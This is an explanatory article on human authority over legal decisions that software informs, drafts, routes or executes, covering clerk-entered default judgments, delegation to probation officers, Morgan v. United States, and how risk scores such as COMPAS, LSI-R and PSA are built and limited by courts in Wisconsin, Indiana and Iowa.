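# Human authority over legal decisions that AI informs, drafts, routes or carries out

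## What it means for a person to hold decision authority in a legal case

Decision authority is the legal power to settle a question in a case, together with responsibility for the result. A trial judge has it when sentencing a defendant, and an agency official has it when setting a price or refusing a benefit. Judges and officials get help from others, such as clerks who check papers, probation officers who write reports on defendants, and experts who give opinions. Courts set rules for how far these people may help long before artificial intelligence (AI) was offered to them, and any answer about software still has to start with those rules.

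### One case from filing to order

Suppose a lender sues a borrower from another state in an American federal court for $90,000 due on a promissory note. The lender's lawyer files a complaint. The clerk of court, who runs the court's office and is not a judge, enters the case in the docket, the official list of everything that happens in the case. The clerk has no say in this, because Rule 79 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title X. District Courts and Clerks*, requires every civil action to be entered. The docket is now kept in a case-management system, the software that holds a court or agency's files, deadlines, queues, orders and notices. The federal courts' system is called CM/ECF.

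Next the lender has the papers delivered to the borrower, who has a fixed time to answer. If the borrower contests the debt, a judge must rule on motions and perhaps hold a trial. Granting or denying a motion is a decision in the full sense, because two competent judges could read the same papers and rule differently.

Suppose the borrower never answers the lawsuit. *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024), written for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveys how federal trial courts handle this. The lender first asks the clerk to enter a default, a formal note that the borrower failed to respond. The clerk checks that the papers reached the borrower properly, that the time to answer has run out and that no answer is on file. The lender then asks for a default judgment. If the claim is for a "sum certain", an amount that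 needs at most some arithmetic, Rule 55 directs the clerk to enter judgment for it. *Requesting Default Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma, lists the required paperwork, which includes a sworn statement of the amount and, if the defendant is an individual, another that the defendant is not a child, not legally incompetent and not recently in the armed forces. A personal injury claim generally goes to a judge, because someone has to decide what the injury is worth.

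So the borrower can end up owing $90,000 under a judgment that no judge has read. The usual justification is that the clerk's part is "ministerial", which the dictionary definition quoted by Lee and Cantone describes as following instructions rather than using discretion, judgment or skill. Stamping a filing is ministerial, but setting a sentence isn't, because it requires discretion. Whether a step is ministerial depends on how much choice it leaves open, regardless of the stakes.

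In practice, it is not always clear whether a clerk entering a default is doing a clerical task or exercising judgment. The borrower may have been discussing a settlement with the lender or may have asked for more time, and the record the clerk checks may show neither. The name on the proof of delivery may differ slightly from the name in the complaint. The reporter of the committee on the civil rules told its members that entering a default "is not purely a ministerial act", and that a clerk's default judgment is even less so. Courts also differ on whether clerks should enter these judgments. Of the 88 districts that answered Lee and Cantone, 36 let the clerk enter judgment for a sum certain, as the rule provides, and 34 send every such request to a judge. In the remaining 18, the clerk formally has the power but rarely or never uses it. One clerk's office had written procedures for entering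 these judgments but was forwarding every request to a judge.

The people who drafted the rule debated this in November 1935. George Donworth, a Seattle attorney, asked whether a clerk should ever have the right to enter a judgment. William Mitchell, the chair, wanted to save "five or ten minutes of the judge's time". George Wickersham added that a judge uses no more judgment in these cases than a clerk does, and that the defendant can still ask the court to reopen the matter. A similar safeguard remains in Justia's *Rule 77*, which lets the court suspend, alter or rescind the clerk's action for good cause. There is a decent argument for letting someone other than a judge take a step when the papers already determine the answer and a judge can undo a mistake. The same argument applies to software, but in both cases it fails when a fact that matters isn't in the papers.

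### Taking help without handing over the decision

*Rule 2.9* of the American Bar Association's model code of conduct for judges permits a judge to consult court staff whose job is to assist with judging, but the judge must not give up "the responsibility personally to decide the matter". The judge may also obtain written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, if the parties get notice and a chance to respond.

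Criminal courts have had to be more exact about who holds decision authority because probation officers do so much of the work. An officer investigates a convicted person, writes the presentence report for the judge, and may later supervise the same person after prison, during a period called supervised release. In *United States v. Bernardine* (2001), a federal appeals case decided by the Eleventh Circuit, an officer reported that Dominic Bernardine had broken the conditions of his supervised release. The officer sent the judge a petition with four boxes at the bottom: no action, a warrant, a summons, or a request to change the conditions. The judge put an X next to the summons and signed. The officer then arranged the date and place and gave Bernardine the notice.

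A judge responded to a petition by marking an X in a box to have Bernardine summoned, and an officer set the time and place. Bernardine did not appear, and a trial court convicted him of contempt. He argued that no judge had ordered him to be anywhere in particular. The appeals court agreed that the X was too vague to count as a specific order, but it upheld the conviction because the judge had decided whether to summon him and the officer had supplied only the details. Quoting an earlier case, the court wrote that courts may use this kind of help as long as a judicial officer "retains and exercises ultimate responsibility". Marking a box is about the smallest act that could count as exercising responsibility, and the court did not discuss how carefully the judge had read the petition.

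A probation officer may not make some other decisions. In an opinion published on FindLaw, the Fifth Circuit treated the conditions of supervised release as part of the sentence, and therefore as the judge's responsibility. A judge may let a probation officer decide the details of a condition, but not whether the person must attend a treatment programme at all. Courts still disagree about cases that fall between the two. Corsico (2025) describes a standard condition under which the officer decides whether someone on release must warn a third party of the risk he or she might pose to that party. Five federal appeals courts have allowed this delegation, while two have held that it transfers the core of sentencing, which the Constitution reserves to judges.

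### "The one who decides must hear"

A person can also keep the formal power to decide without actually deciding. That was the complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had lowered the maximum rates that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, under a statute that required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the evidence and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed the order, which cited careful consideration of the entire record. The agencies alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence or looked at their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to staff.

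The government's lawyers answered that the law presumes officials do their duty, and that government agencies could not function if every losing party could challenge whether the official who signed an order had really considered the case. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the Court, did not accept this. He reasoned that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume the official considered the evidence. An assistant had heard the argument in this case, but the Secretary alone took responsibility for the order, and according to the market agencies he had heard nothing. Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." The Court left open whether the Secretary could have delegated the whole job to the assistant, including issuing the order.

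The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "hear" broadly. It allowed assistants to investigate, an examiner to take testimony, competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, and parties to argue in writing. But the person who decides must "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies the result. The Court sent the case back for a finding on whether the agencies had received a proper hearing.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. The Secretary testified to reading parts of it to get the general sense, and to reading the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the argument at home. The officials who had presented the government's side wrote 180 findings, and the Secretary signed them after changing a few rates. Asked whether the conclusion was independent, the Secretary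 said it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of those officials.

The Court struck the order down, mainly because the agencies never saw the findings until the order arrived and so had no chance to contest them. As for how much the Secretary had read, the justices were willing to assume that he had understood enough. They did not say until they refused a rehearing that he had failed to make the necessary findings by personally considering the evidence, and that this fell short of the 1936 standard. They then stated both points flatly.

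In another round of the same dispute, the agencies' lawyers tried the most obvious way of checking and questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1941, three years after the earlier ruling, that he should never have had to answer, any more than a judge would. The duty remains firm, but outsiders can mostly check compliance only from the record and the stated reasons. *Morgan* concerned one statute and human assistants, so applying it to software is an argument by analogy. The analogy is easy to make because Hughes called the Secretary's duty "akin to that of a judge", and a language model can produce 180 findings in a few minutes.

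### Four things software can do in a case

Software can inform a decision, draft it, route the case, or carry out the decision. The person's remaining role differs a good deal among these uses.

A familiar example of a tool informing a legal decision is the risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely people with similar recorded traits are to reoffend or miss court. A judge sees it when deciding on release or a sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these scores, points out that the judge may know things the tool has no data on, such as expressions of remorse, and may care about things it does not estimate, such as deterrence. The judge still has to weigh the score against these considerations and make the decision.

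Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has settled on the judgment. In a survey he co-authored, over 60% of the 112 federal judges had used AI at least once in their work. Rodriguez decides before he reads a draft, unlike the Secretary of Agriculture, who reacted to one already written. A judge who works as Rodriguez does still has to check that the reasons in the draft are correct and that they are the reasons for the decision.

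Routing means using software to sort cases, which determines who sees a case, when, and how closely. It doesn't require AI. In many districts, CM/ECF sends anything labeled "motion" to the judge's chambers, so a court that wants its clerk to handle requests for entry of default has to give them another label, such as "application". Lee and Cantone found at least two districts where the plaintiff can file under either label, so the plaintiff's choice determines whether a judge or a clerk looks at the request. People still have to set the sorting rules and notice when a case has gone to the wrong place, but these errors are hard to notice because people don't see the cases that never reach them.

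Sorting systems also tend to have a default in the software sense, which is what happens to a case if the responsible person does nothing. One court's queue might hold each proposed order until a judge signs it, while another's releases each order on Friday unless a judge objects. A judge too busy to look at an order would delay it in the first court and issue it in the second.

CM/ECF can already list cases like the borrower's, in which the time to answer has run out, but someone has to run the report and act on it, and clerk's offices generally do not monitor these deadlines in a centralised, automated way. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes steps in other software as well as producing text, could read the list, check the proof of delivery, enter the default and notify both sides before any person had opened the file. The human work would then be to decide beforehand which entries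 the agent may make and to reverse afterwards the ones it got wrong, such as the default of a borrower whose lawyer had agreed on an extension by telephone.

Whichever of these the software does, the person responsible may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. How strong this bias is among judges is an empirical question. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines published in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, states that judges are solely responsible for their decisions and cautions against overreliance on AI. It also warns that a judge who consults AI may absorb information the parties never had a chance to rebut, a concern similar to the one in the 1938 case. Automation bias is hard to detect from outside because a judge who weighed the evidence and one who simply approved the software's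 output can sign identical orders.

Appeals courts have so far dealt mainly with software that informs. They apply an advisory standard, best known from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016), under which the person who decides may consider the tool's output, but the output may not determine the decision. Courts developed this standard for a score that a judge reads before pronouncing a sentence, which the judge must do with or without the score. Other software does more than advise. It may draft a ruling with the reasons already written, sort cases before the judge opens the file, or, as an AI agent, make a docket entry before anyone has decided anything. Whether the advisory standard still works for these uses is an open question.

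## How a risk score is produced and reaches the sentencing judge

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report given to the judge included a bar chart that scored his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reports these facts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The chart came from COMPAS, software sold by Northpointe, now called equivant. Before the judge saw the chart, people at the company and in the state's corrections department had made several choices that affected the scores.

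### What the tools are for

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's department chose it as the statewide tool in 2012. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which has a similar purpose, descends from a questionnaire that Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed in the early 1980s. In *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, Vose, Cullen and Smith quote Andrews and Bonta's list of suitable uses, which includes finding targets for treatment, making probation decisions and choosing security levels inside institutions, but not setting the length of a prison term.

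The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial, not for sentencing. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), two researchers built it for the foundation now called Arnold Ventures and finished in 2013, using about 750,000 cases of defendants whom courts had released. Its whole calculation is public, so it is the easiest of the three to follow.

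COMPAS, the PSA and the LSI-R all remain current, though it is hard to say how many courts use each. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat COMPAS and the PSA as the prominent American examples. *Level of Service Suite*, a 2026 brochure from the LSI-R's publisher, MHS, lists 195 North American organisations that use the LSI-R or its successor, the LS/CMI. These customers can include prisons and probation agencies, so the figure doesn't show how many judges see a score. In 2019 four states (Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah) used the PSA statewide.

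Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in use rely on conventional statistics. They found only one working system built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### From the interview to a total

An LSI-R assessment starts with an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. A trained practitioner scores 54 items on ten topics, including criminal history, work, family, friends, drugs and attitudes. Some items are yes-or-no questions. For others, the interviewer gives a rating from 3 (satisfactory) to 0 (very unsatisfactory). A "yes", a 1 or a 0 adds one point to the total, while a 2 or a 3 adds nothing. An interviewer who hears about a strained marriage has to decide whether it is "relatively satisfactory" with room for improvement, which adds nothing, or "relatively unsatisfactory", which adds a point. A few such judgments can move a defendant into a different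 risk category.

COMPAS combines the criminal file with the person's own answers. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) lets each agency collect those answers on a form, in a scripted interview or in a "guided discussion". The PSA needs no interview. Its developers tested interview questions and found they did not improve the predictions, so the nine factors come from the person's age, the current charge and court records.

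Developers next decide how much each item counts. The LSI-R gives every item the same weight. The developers of COMPAS and the PSA derived weights from what had happened to earlier defendants, so they first had to choose an outcome to predict. COMPAS's general scale predicts any arrest within two years, whether the offence is minor or serious. The PSA's scale for new crime also counts arrests, including a citation or summons. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and many crimes never lead to one. Northpointe built its pretrial scale from data on defendants in Kent County, Michigan, and Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) notes that some felonies outside the county may also have gone uncounted.

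Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the PSA's full points tables. Suppose a 22-year-old is arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. On the scale for new arrests, being under 23 adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, for a total of 7. That converts to 5 on the final scale of 1 to 6. If the defendant had been 23 when arrested, the total would have been 5 and the final score 4. In the data behind the tool, 48% of people who scored 5 had new criminal activity before trial, compared with 30% of those who scored 4.

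A defence lawyer can redo that sum on paper. With the LSI-R, the lawyer can learn the scoring rule from published research, but MHS sells the forms and the manual. COMPAS is the least transparent. Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) names the five inputs to the violence score: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking supervision rules. It also prints a formula, in which the software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but every weight appears only as the letter "w". *Pretrial Assessments*, from the national association of pretrial services agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who say that the owner refuses to share the tool's factors, weights, scaling and detailed validations. This slightly overstates the secrecy, because the guide does name the factors in the violence score.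 Loomis argued that the secrecy violated due process.

The guide shows how much age matters through the example of a hypothetical 51-year-old man with three arrests for assault, one for a violent property offence and one for a weapons offence. He scores 10 out of 10 for history of violence but only 3 for risk of future violence, mainly because he is older and police first arrested him at 33. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his risk score would be 8.

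### From the total to the word "high"

A COMPAS total means little by itself, so the software compares it with the totals of a norm group, a large sample of people whom agencies assessed earlier. It ranks the group from lowest to highest and divides it into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 therefore places a person above about 70% of the norm group. A decile does not give the probability of reoffending, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance. A small difference in the total can change the label. In the mixed national norm group, a violence total of −1.3 falls in decile 7, which is medium, and −1.1 falls in decile 8, which is high.

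The choice of norm group matters because a total that is high among probationers can be ordinary among prisoners. COMPAS offered eight such groups, and the agency chose which one to use. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that a sentencing court doesn't know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report about Wisconsin's assessments, COMPAS had been using the composite group, which Northpointe drew from sites across the country. The draft's purpose was to choose a better one. The chart didn't show which group was used or that a replacement was being considered.

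Agencies can also move the cut-offs. Northpointe suggests that, depending on local "tolerance of risk", a rural community might start "high" risk of violence at a score of 7, while a city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. The LSI-R also has no single set of cut-offs. Colorado Department of Public Safety's *The Level of Service Inventory (LSI)* (2008) shows that a total of 27 was "medium" for the state's probation service and "high" for its prisons. Under the publisher's norms, people with totals of 26 to 30 had a 43% chance of reoffending within a year, whichever label they received.

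The wording can mislead even when the calculation is public. The PSA turns its violence score into a yes-or-no "violence flag", which switches on at a score of 4 or more out of 6. In the data used to build the tool, 4.3% of people who scored 4 had new violent criminal activity before trial, as did 11.1% of those who scored 6. A judge who sees only the flag could easily assume the risk is much higher.

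### Into the presentence report

An officer who disagrees with a COMPAS result can recommend a different risk level and record why. Northpointe expects officers to do this in 8% to 15% of cases, because the software misses some circumstances. The assessment then goes into the file with the presentence report. For the PSA, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells agencies to list the result for each of the nine factors and to keep the three scores separate, so that a judge can see what produced them. Local officials must also decide in advance which conditions of release match which scores, and write a table that shows this.

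The officer who wrote Loomis's presentence report cautioned that the scores were meant to identify people who could benefit from help and to decide what supervision should address, not to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that high risk of violence, high risk of recidivism and "high pre-trial risk" were all factors in the appropriate sentence. The pretrial scale estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new felony while awaiting trial, and that period was already over. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

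### What a group rate says about one person

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people and rates 300 of them high risk. Over the next two years, 180 of those 300 (60%) reoffend and the other 120 do not.

At sentencing, a judge can't tell the 180 from the 120 by the label alone. The judge may fairly conclude that a defendant in this group is more likely than not to reoffend, but treating the label as a finding that each defendant will reoffend would be wrong for two in every five. Northpointe likewise tells staff in its guide that the scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual".

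All prediction works this way, including a judge's hunch, which also rests on experience with other people. Insurers use the same reasoning to charge young drivers more, a comparison Northpointe itself makes. A 60% rate is evidence, but it depends on which facts the tool uses to form the group. The 51-year-old in Northpointe's example looks dangerous when grouped with people who have violent records, but fairly safe when grouped with people his age. Evidence that he has stopped drinking, or has threatened a witness, might change the assessment again, and the judge would have to find out whether it was true.

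The example also shows that raising the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose that 140 of the 700 people below the "high" line reoffend as well. If the agency reserves the label for the 100 highest scores, and 75 of those people reoffend, the number of people labelled "high" who don't reoffend falls from 120 to 25. But the number who reoffend without the label rises from 140 to 245. The tool has not become better or worse. Someone has decided how many mistaken "high" labels to accept in order to identify one more person who will reoffend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe that as a value judgement that the data cannot settle.

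### What the accuracy studies measure

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. An AUC of 0.70 means the tool ranks about 70 in 100 such pairs correctly, not that 70% of the people rated high risk reoffend.

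*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, for which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a range of 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Six of these studies covered the LSI-R, with a range of 0.58 to 0.69, and one covered COMPAS. The two reviews describe similar numbers differently, so a judge who hears only the description learns very little. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the sentencing evidence "poor to moderate", partly because so many studies left out other measures.

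In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue that the tools should be compared with a judge who has a few minutes to read a file, and that decades of research favour statistical prediction over unaided judgement. Fazel and colleagues agree that the tools typically do better than unstructured human judgement. But they rated 14 of their 16 main studies at high risk of bias, often because researchers had no data on crimes committed in another state. Small studies and studies by a tool's developers tended to report better results.

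An AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted rates match what happens. If a calibrated tool gives a group of people a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% of them will reoffend. Halving all of that tool's predictions would make them far too low but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, only two reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual offending. One of them found that the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. For most sentencing tools, then, a judge may not be able to find out reliably what share of people with a given label reoffend.

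## What appeals courts allow a risk score to do at sentencing

Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge should never have considered his COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court denied his request in July 2016. The majority held that a judge may consider such a score within limits, and defence lawyers in other states now cite those limits in court. The decision binds only Wisconsin, because the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

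### The charges and the sentence

Prosecutors believed that Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him as a repeat offender with five counts: recklessly endangering safety, fleeing an officer, driving a car without the owner's consent, and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had only driven the car after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to driving without consent. Prosecutors dismissed the other three counts but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing. The sentence still could not exceed the maximum for the two remaining charges, which for Loomis was seventeen and a half years.

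The judge gave Loomis consecutive sentences of four years for fleeing and seven for driving the car. Of those eleven years, six were confinement and five were extended supervision in the community. The six-year figure in some accounts covers only the confinement.

At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". But the judge also disbelieved Loomis's account of the shooting and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. Loomis's lawyer conceded on appeal that he would not be challenging the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. These facts made it hard to show that the score had harmed Loomis.

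### Three objections under due process

Loomis argued that the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the formula was secret, the score described a group rather than him, and the software took gender into account.

Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge had denied a defendant due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin majority thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions with the answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, so he could check those answers and argue that the score was wrong.

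This is a fair answer about the inputs, but it doesn't cover the weights. A defendant who agrees that he has 12 arrests still can't argue that the software gives them too much weight, because he doesn't know how much weight it gives them.

The majority also had conflicting research on whether the scores were accurate. A New York state agency had found the general reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. The state's final study in 2010 found it reliable, although the violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Less than two months before the decision, ProPublica had reported that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a high rating and then not reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The majority said it was in no position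 to judge the science, and it based warnings to sentencing judges on these disputes.

The majority partly agreed with Loomis's objection to the use of group data. Wisconsin's own corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. The majority wrote that if such a score were the determinative factor, it would be doubtful whether the defendant had received an individual sentence. But it reasoned that a judge who considers the score along with everything else has more information about the defendant, and can disregard a score that doesn't fit.

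The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, again because the formula was secret. The state said the software compared men with other men and women with other women. Loomis suspected that it treated being male as a risk factor in itself. The majority held that using gender was acceptable either way if it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which concerns unequal treatment by the state, so the court did not decide whether one would have succeeded.

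### What the judge may and may not do

The Wisconsin opinion lists three permitted uses of a risk score. A judge may consider the score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, when assessing whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and when setting the terms of probation or supervision and the response to violations. Those terms include drug testing, electronic monitoring and how often the person must report.

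A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The majority reasoned that sentencing also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence, which a prediction of reoffending does not address. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

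Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must set out these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe has used its ownership of COMPAS to withhold how the software weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
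- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study that checks it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and new norms as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The majority expected this list of cautions to change. For example, if someone tested COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, the report would have to drop the caution about the lack of such testing or explain the results.

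The permitted and forbidden uses don't fit together very well. A judge who keeps a low-risk offender out of prison because of a score has used it to help determine whether somebody goes to prison. Reading "determine" as "decide alone" would remove the conflict but leave the separate rule about the determinative factor with almost nothing to add. A conflict also remains if low scores may help defendants but high scores may not hurt them, because the court lets judges use the score when asking whether an offender is safe to supervise in the community, and if not, the usual alternative is prison. The judge in Loomis's case reasoned in much this way when refusing probation.

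### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried about the wording. The lower appeals court had asked whether due process prohibits judges from *relying* on COMPAS. The majority answered that judges may *consider* it, but at times used the two words interchangeably. Roggensack cited dictionary definitions under which relying on something means depending on it or putting full confidence in it, while considering it means observing, contemplating or weighing it. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

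The distinction is clear when a judge reads the sentence off the score, which is reliance, or explains why the score is unpersuasive, which is only consideration. It is less clear when a judge "weighs" the score, because a factor with any weight can tip a close decision, and a judge whose decision it tips has both weighed it and depended on it. Roggensack also said the trial judge mentioned COMPAS only in passing, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's statement naming the risk tools as a reason for ruling out probation.

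Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but also wanted the sentencing judge to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. Abrahamson accepted that trial judges are busy, but thought this would keep them up to date with the research and give an appeals court something to review. Abrahamson also objected that the justices did not understand COMPAS, and wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

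### Indiana separates the length of a sentence from how it is served

Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had set a different limit on the use of risk scores in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high category, and a separate questionnaire showed a high probability of a substance dependence disorder. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

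One of the judge's remarks shows that the difference between two uses of a score can be slight. In the transcript, the judge calls Malenchik's risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI" (the substance-abuse questionnaire) and then immediately says there are several things to do. The court reporter put no punctuation after "high" or "SASSI". If the sentence ends after "SASSI", the judge was using the results to assess how dangerous Malenchik was, but if it ends after "high", he was using them to plan treatment. The justices said they could not tell which the judge meant.

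The Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence because the judge had given plenty of reasons besides the risk scores, including his record and the fact that he committed the crime while on probation. The court held that a score may help a judge decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, what probation should involve, and whether to send the person to a treatment programme. But a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and it is not meant to set the "gross length" of a sentence. The court also wrote that judges should consider the scores where possible. It rejected the view, expressed by Indiana's intermediate appeals court in an earlier case, that scoring models undercut the judge's duty to craft an individual sentence.

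The justices had two reasons for the restriction. The sentencing judge might see the same facts differently from the interviewer who scored the LSI-R. The LSI-R manual also states that the tool was never designed "to assist in establishing the just penalty".

The court decided *J.S. v. State* (2010) on the same day as *Malenchik*. J.S., unlike Malenchik, wanted his score to count. He had a relatively low LSI-R score and complained that the trial judge had not treated it as mitigating, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of the case. He lost on the *Malenchik* reasoning, and his eight-year sentence for child molesting stood, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*. The Indiana rule therefore applies to low scores as well as high ones.

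This rule is clearer than Wisconsin's, but it still lets a risk score make a large difference to how long a defendant spends in prison. Suppose two defendants each receive six years, and a judge suspends two years for the first and four for the second because the second has a lower score. The first will spend up to four years in prison and the second up to two. A defendant would probably not see that as a question about how the sentence is served.

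### Iowa and the missing objection

Montez Guise and Sean Gordon each asked the Iowa Supreme Court to rule that a judge's use of risk tools had violated due process. The court decided both cases in December 2018 without ruling on that question, though commentators often list them alongside *Loomis*.

Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after breaking into his ex-girlfriend's apartment despite a no-contact order. The prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence with probation. The presentence report contained one sentence about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which it said indicated that he "should be supervised at an intensive level". Although this recommendation was about how closely to supervise Guise in the community, the judge cited the risk level in rejecting the plea agreement and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

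An intermediate appeals court threw out Montez Guise's sentence because it found no law authorising the use of a risk-scoring tool at sentencing. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court reversed that ruling because Guise had never made that argument. He had argued due process, but only on appeal. His lawyer had not objected to the report at the sentencing hearing, and the justices had no evidence about how the tool worked.

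Gordon pleaded guilty to sexually abusing a fourteen-year-old. His report contained scores from two tools that assess the risk of sexual reoffending. One put him at average risk and the other at high risk. His lawyer told the judge that the defence objected only to the report's recommendation about holding him in custody. The justices explained in *State of Iowa vs. Sean David Gordon* (2018) that a defendant may sometimes challenge a sentence for the first time on appeal, but not when the challenge depends on facts that nobody has put before a court. They asked how they could assess a tool they knew nothing about. Both men could still bring a separate action claiming that their lawyers had been ineffective.

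The rule makes sense for appeals courts, which don't take evidence, but it puts a heavy burden on defence lawyers. Justice Brent Appel, who agreed with the result in both cases, pointed out in *Guise* that a defendant normally gets the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. That may be enough time to ask for warnings like those in *Loomis*, but not to find an expert, get a court to pay for one and examine a statistical model. A defendant who asks for more time may spend the extra weeks in jail, perhaps while hoping for probation.

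Iowa judges may not hold dismissed charges, or arrests that led to no conviction, against a defendant at sentencing. Appel also warned that if a tool counts arrests, they can still affect the sentence through the score, and secrecy can hide this. He compared risk scores with the FBI's old "bullet match" evidence, which experts presented for over a decade without explaining how little a match meant.

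The next year, in *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court again declined to decide the due process claim because the defendant had not raised it in time. But it found that judges have discretion to consider the tools, which "on their face" provide pertinent information. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) quoted that passage in rejecting nearly identical claims. "On their face" is a low standard because it doesn't require anyone to have checked whether the information is right.

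Two recent Iowa appeals involving this discretion had different outcomes. In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the sentence of Ryan Allen, who had complained that his risk assessment counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a prison job. In February 2025, in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa*, the defendant complained that the judge did not realise there was discretion to consider the risk information in the report. The court affirmed his convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence. An Iowa defendant with a favourable score may therefore find it worth appealing if a judge refuses to look at it.

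### Seeing the assessment, and making sure it is accurate

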